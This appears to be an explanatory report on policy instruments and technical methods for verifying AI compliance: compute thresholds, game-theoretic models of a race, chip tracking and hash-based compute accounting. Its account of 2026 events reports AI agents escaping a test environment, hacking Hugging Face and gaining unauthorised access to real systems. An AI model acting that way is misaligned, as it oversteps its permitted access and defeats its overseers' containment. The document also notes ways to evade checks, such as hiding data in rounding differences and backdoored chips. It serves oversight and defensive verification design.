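# Policy instruments that depend on technical verification of AI compliance

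## What technical verification of AI rules is and why policymakers want it

Technical verification of AI rules means checking whether a company or country complies with a rule on artificial intelligence without having to rely on its word. The evidence comes from devices, records, computation, or physical inspection. The rule might cap the size of a training run, keep a shipment of chips inside one country, or require safety tests before a model goes on sale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security, "prover" for the party whose compliance is in question and "verifier" for the party that checks it. The verifier can be a regulator, another state, or an outside body that both sides accept.

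### Rule, check and consequence

Nuclear non-proliferation, which Baker and colleagues take as their model, separates three things that arguments about AI policy tend to conflate: the rule, the check on compliance, and the response to what the check finds. Treaties set the rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and reports suspected violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. Those governments then decide what consequences the offender faces. If a country turns inspectors away, the refusal can count as a sign of guilt, and a treaty can make it a violation in itself.

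Verification without consequences informs the verifier but doesn't stop the prover from carrying on as before. AI policy already often imposes consequences without verification. For example, the United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries because of what their armed forces might do with them, and the restriction also affects harmless civilian buyers. Baker and colleagues argue that if sellers could verify how buyers use the chips, American companies could earn more abroad without the government giving up its security aims.

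Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) made an early proposal to link verification to policy consequences. Under their scheme, an international body certifies jurisdictions that meet minimum standards for advanced AI, and states can withhold specialised hardware from jurisdictions without a certificate. This is a policy instrument in the strict sense because a consequence depends on the result of a check. Much of the design work is deciding how good the evidence must be, who reviews it, and how quickly hardware is cut off after a failed check.

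Hardware can combine verification and enforcement. A chip built to block forbidden workloads detects and prevents a violation at the same moment, without governments meeting first. That speed is both attractive and worrying, and Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such enforcement action. They also warn that careless verification can leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. For example, a prover with valuable model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) has good reason to fear that an inspector with full access could leak them.

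### Why the rules take hold of computing power

Most proposals check compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. AI chips are processors that perform many of these operations in parallel, and a large data centre links thousands of these chips. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

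Such a number translates fairly directly into hardware. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice, it delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then needs 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 30,000 chips working for a little over three months. Those chips would draw tens of megawatts of power.

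*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make compute a practical target for regulation. Large training runs are detectable because they need big buildings and a great deal of electricity. Compute is quantifiable, as the arithmetic above suggests. It is also excludable, because a seller can decline to deliver a chip, whereas no one can control a data set or an algorithm once it has been copied. Finally, the supply chain is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The Dutch company ASML has no commercial rival in making the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside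 the processor and feeds it data.

Because there are so few suppliers, a government that wants to count chips can start with their sales, and a condition of sale needs the consent of only a handful of companies and states. However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that excludability, the ability to deny others access, makes compute contested, since some countries already enforce export controls on key hardware. The political drawback is that buyers restricted by those controls may see a verification scheme as another restriction of the same kind.

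Regulators want to know whether a model is aligned, meaning that its aims and behaviour match what its developers intended, and whether it would help a stranger make a weapon. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that many properties of the most advanced models are hard to verify even for the people who built them, and interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, cannot yet give outsiders reliable proof. The board lists some things that can be checked now or soon: how much compute a developer has, how it divides that compute between training and use, where the hardware is, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed its testing procedures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses similar verification goals, including the location of chips, the absence of a large training run on known chips, and the authenticity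 of reported test results.

The rules therefore regulate what inspectors can count, as an imperfect proxy for what people fear. A verifier may prove that a training run stayed under a set number of operations and still not know whether that was the right number, a problem that Baker and colleagues leave open. Their methods cover activities that use thousands of chips for months, and they concede that a dangerous use of an advanced model may not need that scale. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype computer worm that no compute threshold would cover. Built by researchers at Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere, it runs a freely downloadable model on a single graphics chip and uses the machines it infects to plan further attacks. Weapons are another gap, because any detailed regulation of AI in mobile military devices would probably face severe political obstacles, according to *Verification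 for International AI Governance* (2025).

Regulating compute remains the best available way to oversee frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models, because that work still takes very large numbers of chips. It is a poor way to address harms that need only a few chips.

### The race

A development race is a contest in which companies or states each try to reach more capable AI before their rivals do. Safety testing takes time, staff and chips, which the developer must supply alone, while everyone shares the benefit. Baker and colleagues describe an AI system that, if carelessly secured, would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. A state that secures its own systems still faces the danger from other states' systems, and it has weakened its own industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses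 the standard name for this situation, a prisoner's dilemma. All the racers may be safer if all slow down, but any one that slows alone loses ground.

Verification is supposed to help by letting each competitor see that the others have slowed down too, but whether it helps depends on how reliably the checks detect cheating.

As evidence of competitive pressure, Baker and colleagues point to AI companies that fell short of their safety commitments and rushed out products, and to lawmakers in the United States and China who backed away from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind the other country. The lawmakers' retreat is the stronger evidence, because companies break promises for many reasons, including cost, while American opponents of regulation explicitly cited China.

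Some rules may not need new technology. IFP, a think tank in Washington, notes in a 2026 report that the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce rules at home. But foreign competitors are beyond the reach of American courts and stand to gain if only American companies hold back. On this view, verification matters most between states, while within one country it mainly makes enforcement cheaper and less dependent on what companies choose to disclose.

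### The demand for verification in 2026

Researchers had worked on AI verification since 2020, largely out of public view. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outside review later found that roughly 700 agents had taken part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and a fourth during testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

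On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement on the automation of AI research. Such automation could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. The statement warns that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. Its only request is that the US government support joint work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development.

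The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list of signatures that day. It had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, nearly half the total, followed by OpenAI with 330, Google with 191 and Meta with 62. The total soon reached about 1,337, according to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who also signed. The list was unusual for the seniority of its signers as well as its length. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines; and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped to shape the wording.

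The statement asks for less than some headlines implied. The signers want the option to slow down, but, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the statement does not call on any company to do so now. IFP complains that the text offers no specific justification for its claims and that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies. Under IFP's narrower version, experts would first specify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and at what threshold. Crossing that threshold would then prompt companies to move staff and chips into safety work or into spreading existing AI.

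The statement doesn't use the word "verification" either, but experts who spoke to Nolan said that the companies want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* turns the request into claims that a machine might check: that certain chips are only running models and not training them, that the model in use is the one that passed its tests, and that training follows the agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in this reading. The reading is still a natural one, because a limit on the speed of research inside rival companies is close to meaningless if nobody outside can see the research.

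Governments had their own reasons to want better evidence. According to Nolan, in the two months before the statement the Trump administration restricted advanced models and released them selectively, with few rules and little transparency. Export controls took two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks, and officials' concerns delayed the full release of an OpenAI model.

Politicians and companies soon took up the theme. *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), a statement by a Democratic congressman, backed the signers on 4 August and called for mandatory rules. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a plan for pacing that begins with outside evaluators working inside AI companies. On 16 November, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026)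 reported that ten governments, including the United States, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, had signed a declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. China was not among them. A week later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes Chinese researchers, examined how the two countries could turn shared goals into concrete, checkable claims. It adds that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

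The main instruments under discussion attach different consequences to such claims. Several are still proposals. The entries below describe how each instrument would work.

| Instrument | What must be verified | What a pass earns | What a fail costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional chip sales | The chips are where the buyer says they are, in permitted use | Further shipments | Future supply |
| Offline licences: signed, expiring permissions that a chip checks without a network | The owner has met the terms for renewal | Full capacity for another period | Reduced capacity, or none, after expiry |
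| Cloud access in return for inspection | The customer and its workload match the declaration | Continued computing time | Loss of access |
| Staged commitments | The other party has completed its last step | The next concession | A halt or a reversal |
| Waiting periods inside companies | A new model stays out of the restricted use until the period ends | Permission to use it | A longer wait, disclosure or a penalty |
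| Limits between rival states | No training beyond the agreed limit, declared or hidden | Continued restraint by the other side | Sanctions, or the end of that restraint |

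## How much detection it takes to make restraint rational

A penalty deters cheating only if the cheat expects the verifier to find out often enough, and soon enough, for the penalty to outweigh the gain. Game theory can be used to calculate the required detection rate, which varies a great deal with the stakes.

### The condition for restraint

Suppose two rival states have each promised to hold back some dangerous kind of AI development. Time runs in periods, for example the intervals between inspections. The model needs five quantities:

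- c is each state's payoff per period while both hold back.
- t is the payoff per period to a state that cheats in secret while the other keeps its word.
- d is each state's payoff per period once restraint has collapsed into an open race.
- δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one.
- p is the chance per period that the verifier finds the cheating.

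Cheating pays best and open racing worst, so t > c > d. Once cheating comes to light, restraint ends for good.

A state that complies for ever collects c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). Suppose it cheats for one period and then goes back to complying if nobody has noticed. It gains t − c at once. With probability p the verifier catches it, and from the next period on it receives d where it would have had c, a loss worth δ(c − d)/(1 − δ) today. Cheating fails to pay when the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

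t − c ≤ pδ(c − d)/(1 − δ), or p ≥ (1 − δ)(t − c) / (δ(c − d)).

A state that plans to cheat until someone catches it faces the same threshold, because it takes the same gamble again each period.

With c = 3, t = 5, d = 1 and δ = 0.9, p must be at least about 0.11. At that rate, a cheating state would go undetected for nine periods on average and still do no better than one that complied. If t rises to 20, p must be at least about 0.94. Above t = 21, even certain detection fails to deter cheating, because the gain in the first period exceeds everything the state can lose afterwards. If t is 5 but δ falls to 0.5, p must be 1.

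Verification therefore does most to make restraint rational where the prize for a short lead is modest and both states care about the future, and least where one undetected lead could be decisive. Even a patient government can have a low δ if it expects the contest to end within a period or two, because it then has little future to lose. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) similarly argue that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game that companies play only once, which would weaken their reasons to cooperate.

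Restraint is easier to sustain when the race is worse for everyone. If each state lost 7 a period in an open race (d = −7), the threshold for t = 20 would fall from 0.94 to 0.19. Negotiators can also lower t, for instance by dividing a concession into steps so that a state gains little by cheating on any one of them.

The model is crude. It fixes t, although a real lead in AI might grow with every month of cheating. It treats cheating as all or nothing, with no option to buy better concealment, and assumes that both states know all the payoffs. It also leaves out false alarms, which would make restraint worth less, and does not cover the state that keeps its word.

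### What the betrayed side loses

That state receives a payoff of zero in each period of the detection lag, the time between the violation and its discovery. The table keeps c = 3, t = 5, d = 1 and δ = 0.9, and adds up each state's payoffs over all future periods. For comparison, mutual restraint is worth 30 to each state and an open race from the start is worth 10. If both states cheat, the model treats it as an open race.

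| Chance of detection per period | Total for the cheat | Total for the betrayed state | Confidence in the rival needed before restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 30 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 22.3 | 6.9 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 17.3 | 8.2 | 13% |
| 1 | 14 | 9 | 6% |

At the threshold of 0.11, a state gains nothing by cheating, but if it cheats anyway, its rival ends up with 5, half of what it would have received in an open race. A state might still cheat because it misjudged the odds or values the prize more than expected. A cautious government would therefore want much better detection than the deterrence condition requires. As the last column shows, with a 0.25 chance of detection per period, restraint is the better choice even for a state that thinks its rival is only 29% likely to comply.

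*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for warning signs that are reliable and that appear before a country has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage. Reliable detection alone would be enough to deter a calculating cheat if the penalty were large, but detection must also be early to protect the victim.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if it is sure the other will also show restraint, and otherwise prefers to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, and the difficulty is making each side confident that the other will hold back.

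Every row of the table except the first describes an assurance game. When p is below 0.11, the same payoffs produce a prisoner's dilemma. The dispute over which game AI resembles is therefore partly about how good the checks are. *Verification for International AI Governance* relies on this when it argues that verification can turn a strategic deadlock into a workable compromise.

Askell and colleagues leave open whether AI development will become a collective action problem, and how severe it would be. They list five things that favour cooperation: trust that others will cooperate, large benefits from mutual cooperation, little to lose if others defect, little to gain from defecting, and heavy shared losses if everyone defects. They also note that repeated play can make the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma more like those of a stag hunt, which is easier to solve. Any change that solves the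 prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but some changes that solve the stag hunt do not solve the prisoner's dilemma.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states deciding whether to race for artificial superintelligence face a trust dilemma. Artificial superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who want the United States to race assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that a technology that powerful would also give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and would give whoever ran it enormous power at home. A state that recognized all this would prefer that nobody built it, and would hold back if it believed that others would too.

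One of their examples shows how much the decision depends on that belief. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States abstains, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers equally disastrous, so it builds. Checks that lowered the 20% estimate to below 10% would reverse the decision, even though they would fall well short of certainty.

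The argument is strong against someone who accepts both the decisive advantage and the dangers. It is weaker against a government that believes in the advantage and thinks the dangers small, since for that government a secret lead still looks better than mutual restraint. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a formula for where the line falls. They set the value of mutual restraint at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Restraint is then stable if

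value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × first defector's chance of winning < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a defector needs a better than 74% chance of winning for defection to be rational. Fast detection keeps that chance near 50%, because the other side soon starts racing too. If winning is worth 2, however, the threshold drops to 56%, and detection would have to be very fast to deter defection. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than to a catastrophe, and that allowing for this could make defection more tempting than their formula suggests.

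Others start from the more pessimistic game, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon do in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Arbel and Tokson (2026) reject the premise in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, arguing that competition with China is neither a race nor worth running as one. If they are right, t is small and modest checks would be enough. Governments cannot measure t directly and will act on what they believe it to be.

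### When the time to respond runs out

In the repeated game, a cheater can carry on for years without ever winning. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a leading and a following AI power both pause, and a secret breakout succeeds unless the other side discovers it within a limited response window. If the other side discovers it in time, it restarts and the race resumes.

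In the main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and a race 1.0. Let P be the chance that a breakout attempt is discovered within the window. Restraint is rational if 2.5 ≥ P × 1.0 + (1 − P) × 3.2, which gives P ≥ 32%. At that threshold, a country that tried to break out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Under the model's formula, a government that would accept at most a 10% chance of a successful breakout needs about six times as much monitoring. That much monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement, so neither would sign.

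The window also shrinks as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that both countries keep doubling their compute every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch the paused leader at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. The monitoring needed to deter it roughly doubles over those two years, and after month 18.9 it costs more than the countries are willing to pay. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules it out from the beginning. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

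Gan also argues that a more frightening race does not always help deterrence, which depends on the betrayed side actually restarting. In a version where racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused and lose its position than race, so its threat to restart is not credible. No amount of monitoring deters the follower until about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough for the leader's threat to be believed. The payoffs are illustrative, so the dates are useful mainly for comparing cases. Even when perfect deterrence is available, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects the other to race will race as well.

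### How information changes a race without an agreement

An older group of models covers races in which the competitors have made no agreement. Some of the results seem to weaken the case for verification, since they suggest that more knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability x between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s finishes first, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

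When no team knows any capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level is s = μ/(en), or full safety if that number exceeds 1. At s = μ/(en), the gain from cutting safety by a small amount ε equals the loss. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. More teams and more enmity both lower safety, and a larger μ raises it, because skill then matters more relative to cutting safety.

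In these examples, the risk of disaster is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give a risk of 0% in that case, 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and 42% when everyone knows everything. With five teams, the figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risk, as does a leader that can see a rival close behind. When enmity is low, private knowledge can be riskier than public knowledge. For two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 50% with no knowledge, 78% with private knowledge and 67% with public knowledge.

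In that model, the state with the higher score, x − s, always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the outcome partly random. Two states still choose safety levels, but a lead in x − s only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a "decisiveness" parameter m. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when m = 5 and an 88% chance when m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

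With luck added to the model, public knowledge of states' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart, in which case they compete less, or nearly level, in which case they cut safety sharply. In one worked case, the second effect outweighs the first once m, which measures decisiveness, passes about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built rapidly in response. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40.

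Hostility matters in these models too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. None of this establishes how decisive an AI race would be. But if a small lead wins everything, openness about capability does harm, t is large, and an agreement needs the most detection.

### Knowing that a rival complies and knowing how strong it is

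The information in these models is about capability, x, whereas verifying an agreement requires information about conduct, s. Emery-Xu and colleagues recognise this difference and write that, where agreements are possible, information can improve the outcome by letting states make their own behaviour depend on their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that keeping capabilities secret can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

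Suppose two teams in the 2013 model, with full enmity and μ = 1, agree on full safety. If neither knows either team's capability, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. In the unrestrained race, each team's expected payoff is only 0.25, because half of all wins end in disaster. A team that cheats on the agreement does best by cutting its safety to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff to 0.54. If timely discovery sends both teams back to the unrestrained race, a 15% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, so even limited knowledge of conduct makes this race safer.

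If the teams learn each other's capabilities before they sign, the weaker team can see that it will lose if both play safe. With full enmity, that outcome is worth 0 to it, the same as the race, so it gains nothing by signing and loses nothing if its cheating is discovered. In the terms of the repeated game, c − d is zero and no value of p is high enough to deter cheating. Detection can deter it when enmity is lower. With e = 0.5 and a capability gap of 0.25, the weaker team gets 0.5 from compliance, 0.25 from the race and up to 0.75 from successful cheating, so a 50% chance of discovery is enough to make it comply.

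One party can make an agreement worthwhile for the other by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact, which can be self-enforcing, in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Aarne and Petrie consider the opposite case, where the leader is so confident of winning that it sees no reason to join, and suggest that the laggard offer it concessions.

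Checking a rival's conduct without learning about its capability is harder in practice than in theory. An inspector who counts chips to check a cap on training also learns how large a training run the other side could carry out if the agreement collapsed. Equipment that reported only whether the cap had held would reveal less, which could be valuable in a close and decisive race. But the response window in Gan's model depends on the capability gap and on installed compute, so a government that learned only whether its rival was complying could not tell how quickly it needed to detect a violation.

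## What can be checked about chips, computation and models

The chance of detection was a given number in the repeated game, but in practice it depends on what the verifier is trying to check. Four questions come up in most proposals: how many AI chips exist and where they are, what those chips are running, what a trained model can do, and whether anyone is hiding anything.

### Counting and locating chips

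The simplest check produces a register of chips by site and needs no new technology. The prover declares its chips, inspectors visit each data centre to compare the hardware with the declaration, and cameras then show whether any chips leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses this case to illustrate that physical access can often replace an immature technical method. Governments could start such inspections at once if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in. Chips that prove their location by signal delay would make many visits unnecessary, but they need better protection against tampering.

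New chips are easier to register than old ones because few factories make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a regime that tracks every chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored building. By default, it bars any transfer to buyers outside the agreement, and it halts production at factories that inspectors cannot track. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient today because, in the worst case, governments could stop production altogether. They set aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which would be considerable.

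For chips already sold, the verifier has to work backwards from sales. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

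Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total sales from chip makers' revenue, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. This method shows who owns the chips, but not where they are or who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of the chips they use. The estimate for China also leaves out smuggled chips. Ownership is still a good place to start because it is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

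Far fewer chips have a known location. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that about 15% were in facilities that Epoch AI had located. That figure dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites with the computing power of about 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, out of roughly 15 million worldwide. Epoch AI has since searched more widely, and its *Methodology* puts coverage at 46% of global AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rise from 15% to 46% in about a year suggests that the earlier figure mostly reflected the limits of the search.

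Epoch AI's researchers work from news reports, building permits, company statements and satellite images, without any right to enter the sites. Their *AI data centers* also covers China, and in November 2026 it reported on a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. A verifier with access to sales records and the buildings should be able to do much better.

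### What the chips are running

Compute accounting is one way to check whether chips are training a forbidden model, which a register of chips does not show. The prover lists every job its chips have run, the verifier confirms as many entries as it can, and the prover then shows that the remaining chip time is too short for a violation.

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days. If the verifier confirms 290,000 chip-days, the remaining 10,000 chip-days could supply about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, or about one twenty-ninth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. But 29 such data centres could pool their unconfirmed chip-days and complete the run in a month, so small gaps matter if developers can spread training across many sites.

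Confirming an entry is hard because the evidence consists of trade secrets and customers' data. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic AI risk, published a design for this problem in June 2026. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that prover and verifier are rival states with excellent hackers and that neither will trust a chip the other has made. The design relies on hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The system works as follows:

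1. Taps on the cables between a group of AI servers and the outside world copy all traffic and compute hashes of it. Only the hashes go to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the prover the same signal, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
2. The prover keeps the original traffic and writes a manifest, which declares what each stretch of hashes represents, such as the answer to one user's prompt.
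3. At any later time, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed auditing environment inside the prover's data centre. The prover must supply the matching data, along with the model and the technical details needed to repeat the job.
4. At least three small computer clusters receive the same inputs. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, runs the job again, compares the result with the recorded one and tests whether the job was allowed.
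5. The clusters compare verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. Both sides see it. If all is well, it need contain no more than the hashes that passed.

Both sides need to trust only simple parts such as optical splitters, which are little more than fused strands of glass and which either side can examine in a laboratory. Cankaya avoids jointly trusted chips because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can plant a backdoor by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is almost invisible even under an electron microscope. Each side's cluster can still use fast commercial AI chips for the heavy computation. A small, simple processor gives those chips the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, so a compromised chip cannot just repeat it.

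A prover that cannot produce the data behind a hash has failed the check. If it produces the data but the recomputation gives a different result, the declaration may have been false or the equipment may have malfunctioned, and the parties have to investigate. Cankaya leaves the rules for that investigation to negotiators. This is a serious gap, because a cheating prover can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, and a verifier that treats every malfunction as cheating will soon make the agreement collapse.

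Random sampling reduces the number of records a verifier has to check. If a share f of the records is false and the verifier checks n records at random, the probability of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, provided each check works. With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a prover that falsifies 1% of its records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance when only 0.1% are false. The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one.

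In the repeated game, the chance of detection per period had to be 0.11 for a modest prize and 0.94 for a large one. If a prover falsifies 0.1% of its records, reaching those chances would take about 120 and 2,900 checks per period, respectively. Sampling is much less effective against rare violations, since 3,200 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding a single false record among a million. It is therefore better suited to enforcing a limit on large training runs than a ban on a single dangerous request.

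Recomputation is most useful when repeating an honest computation gives exactly the same output. AI chips round the result of each operation, and the order of operations affects the rounding, so the same model can produce slightly different outputs on different machines. If the verifier has to accept approximate matches, a prover can hide information in the small differences. Tests in 2026 made substantial progress on this problem for inference, the running of a trained model. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced outputs bit for bit with software that imitates several types of Nvidia chip. The prover must record details such as how many requests the chip handled together, but need not slow its own work. *Hawkeye* (2026) tested matrix multiplication, the basic operation of AI models, and its simulators matched all 100,000 random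 examples exactly. Such software is slow, but that is acceptable if the verifier repeats only a small sample.

The taps are less advanced. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues specify a gateway that would hash all traffic and remove hidden signals from the traffic's timing and addressing, but the gateway was still a design in mid-2026. They expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already record traffic with similar equipment, so much of the technology exists. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps at the outer boundary would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, and taps between the machines inside about 0.2% to 1.5%. Taps at the boundary are meant to keep the results of a secret job from getting out, but they do not stop the job from running.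 They work only if guards and sensors ensure that the results have no other way out.

Another design from 2026 can accept imperfect matches. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for smuggled results. The recomputation can use the prover's machines in an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier's machines in an enclosure that the prover controls, or zero-knowledge proofs, which let one side prove a statement about data without showing the data. Such proofs take a lot of computation. Cankaya cites a test in which one AI chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text. At that speed, 300 checks would occupy the chip for 67 hours, which is practical if only a sample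 is checked. However, exact rounding inside such a proof remains unsolved.

*Verification for International AI Governance* puts the recomputation in a neutral data centre, which the parties build and guard together so that neither can see the data inside. The prover sends in the data behind the hashes, the verifier sends in its secret tests, and only the results come out. The hashes could come from security features already in leading AI chips or from purpose-built hardware in the network. The report estimates that off-chip hardware might take as little as several months of focused work, while new on-chip functions would take several years. It rates rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if states had to start verifying at once, but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

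A neutral centre gives the parties one place to guard, but the prover has to send its most valuable secrets there. Cankaya's auditing environments keep the secrets with the prover, but they require many sealed rooms. In each room, the verifier's machines work directly on the prover's models, and a leak of a few bits could matter. Cankaya treats the choice between the two as open, and it may depend more on what intelligence agencies will tolerate than on engineering.

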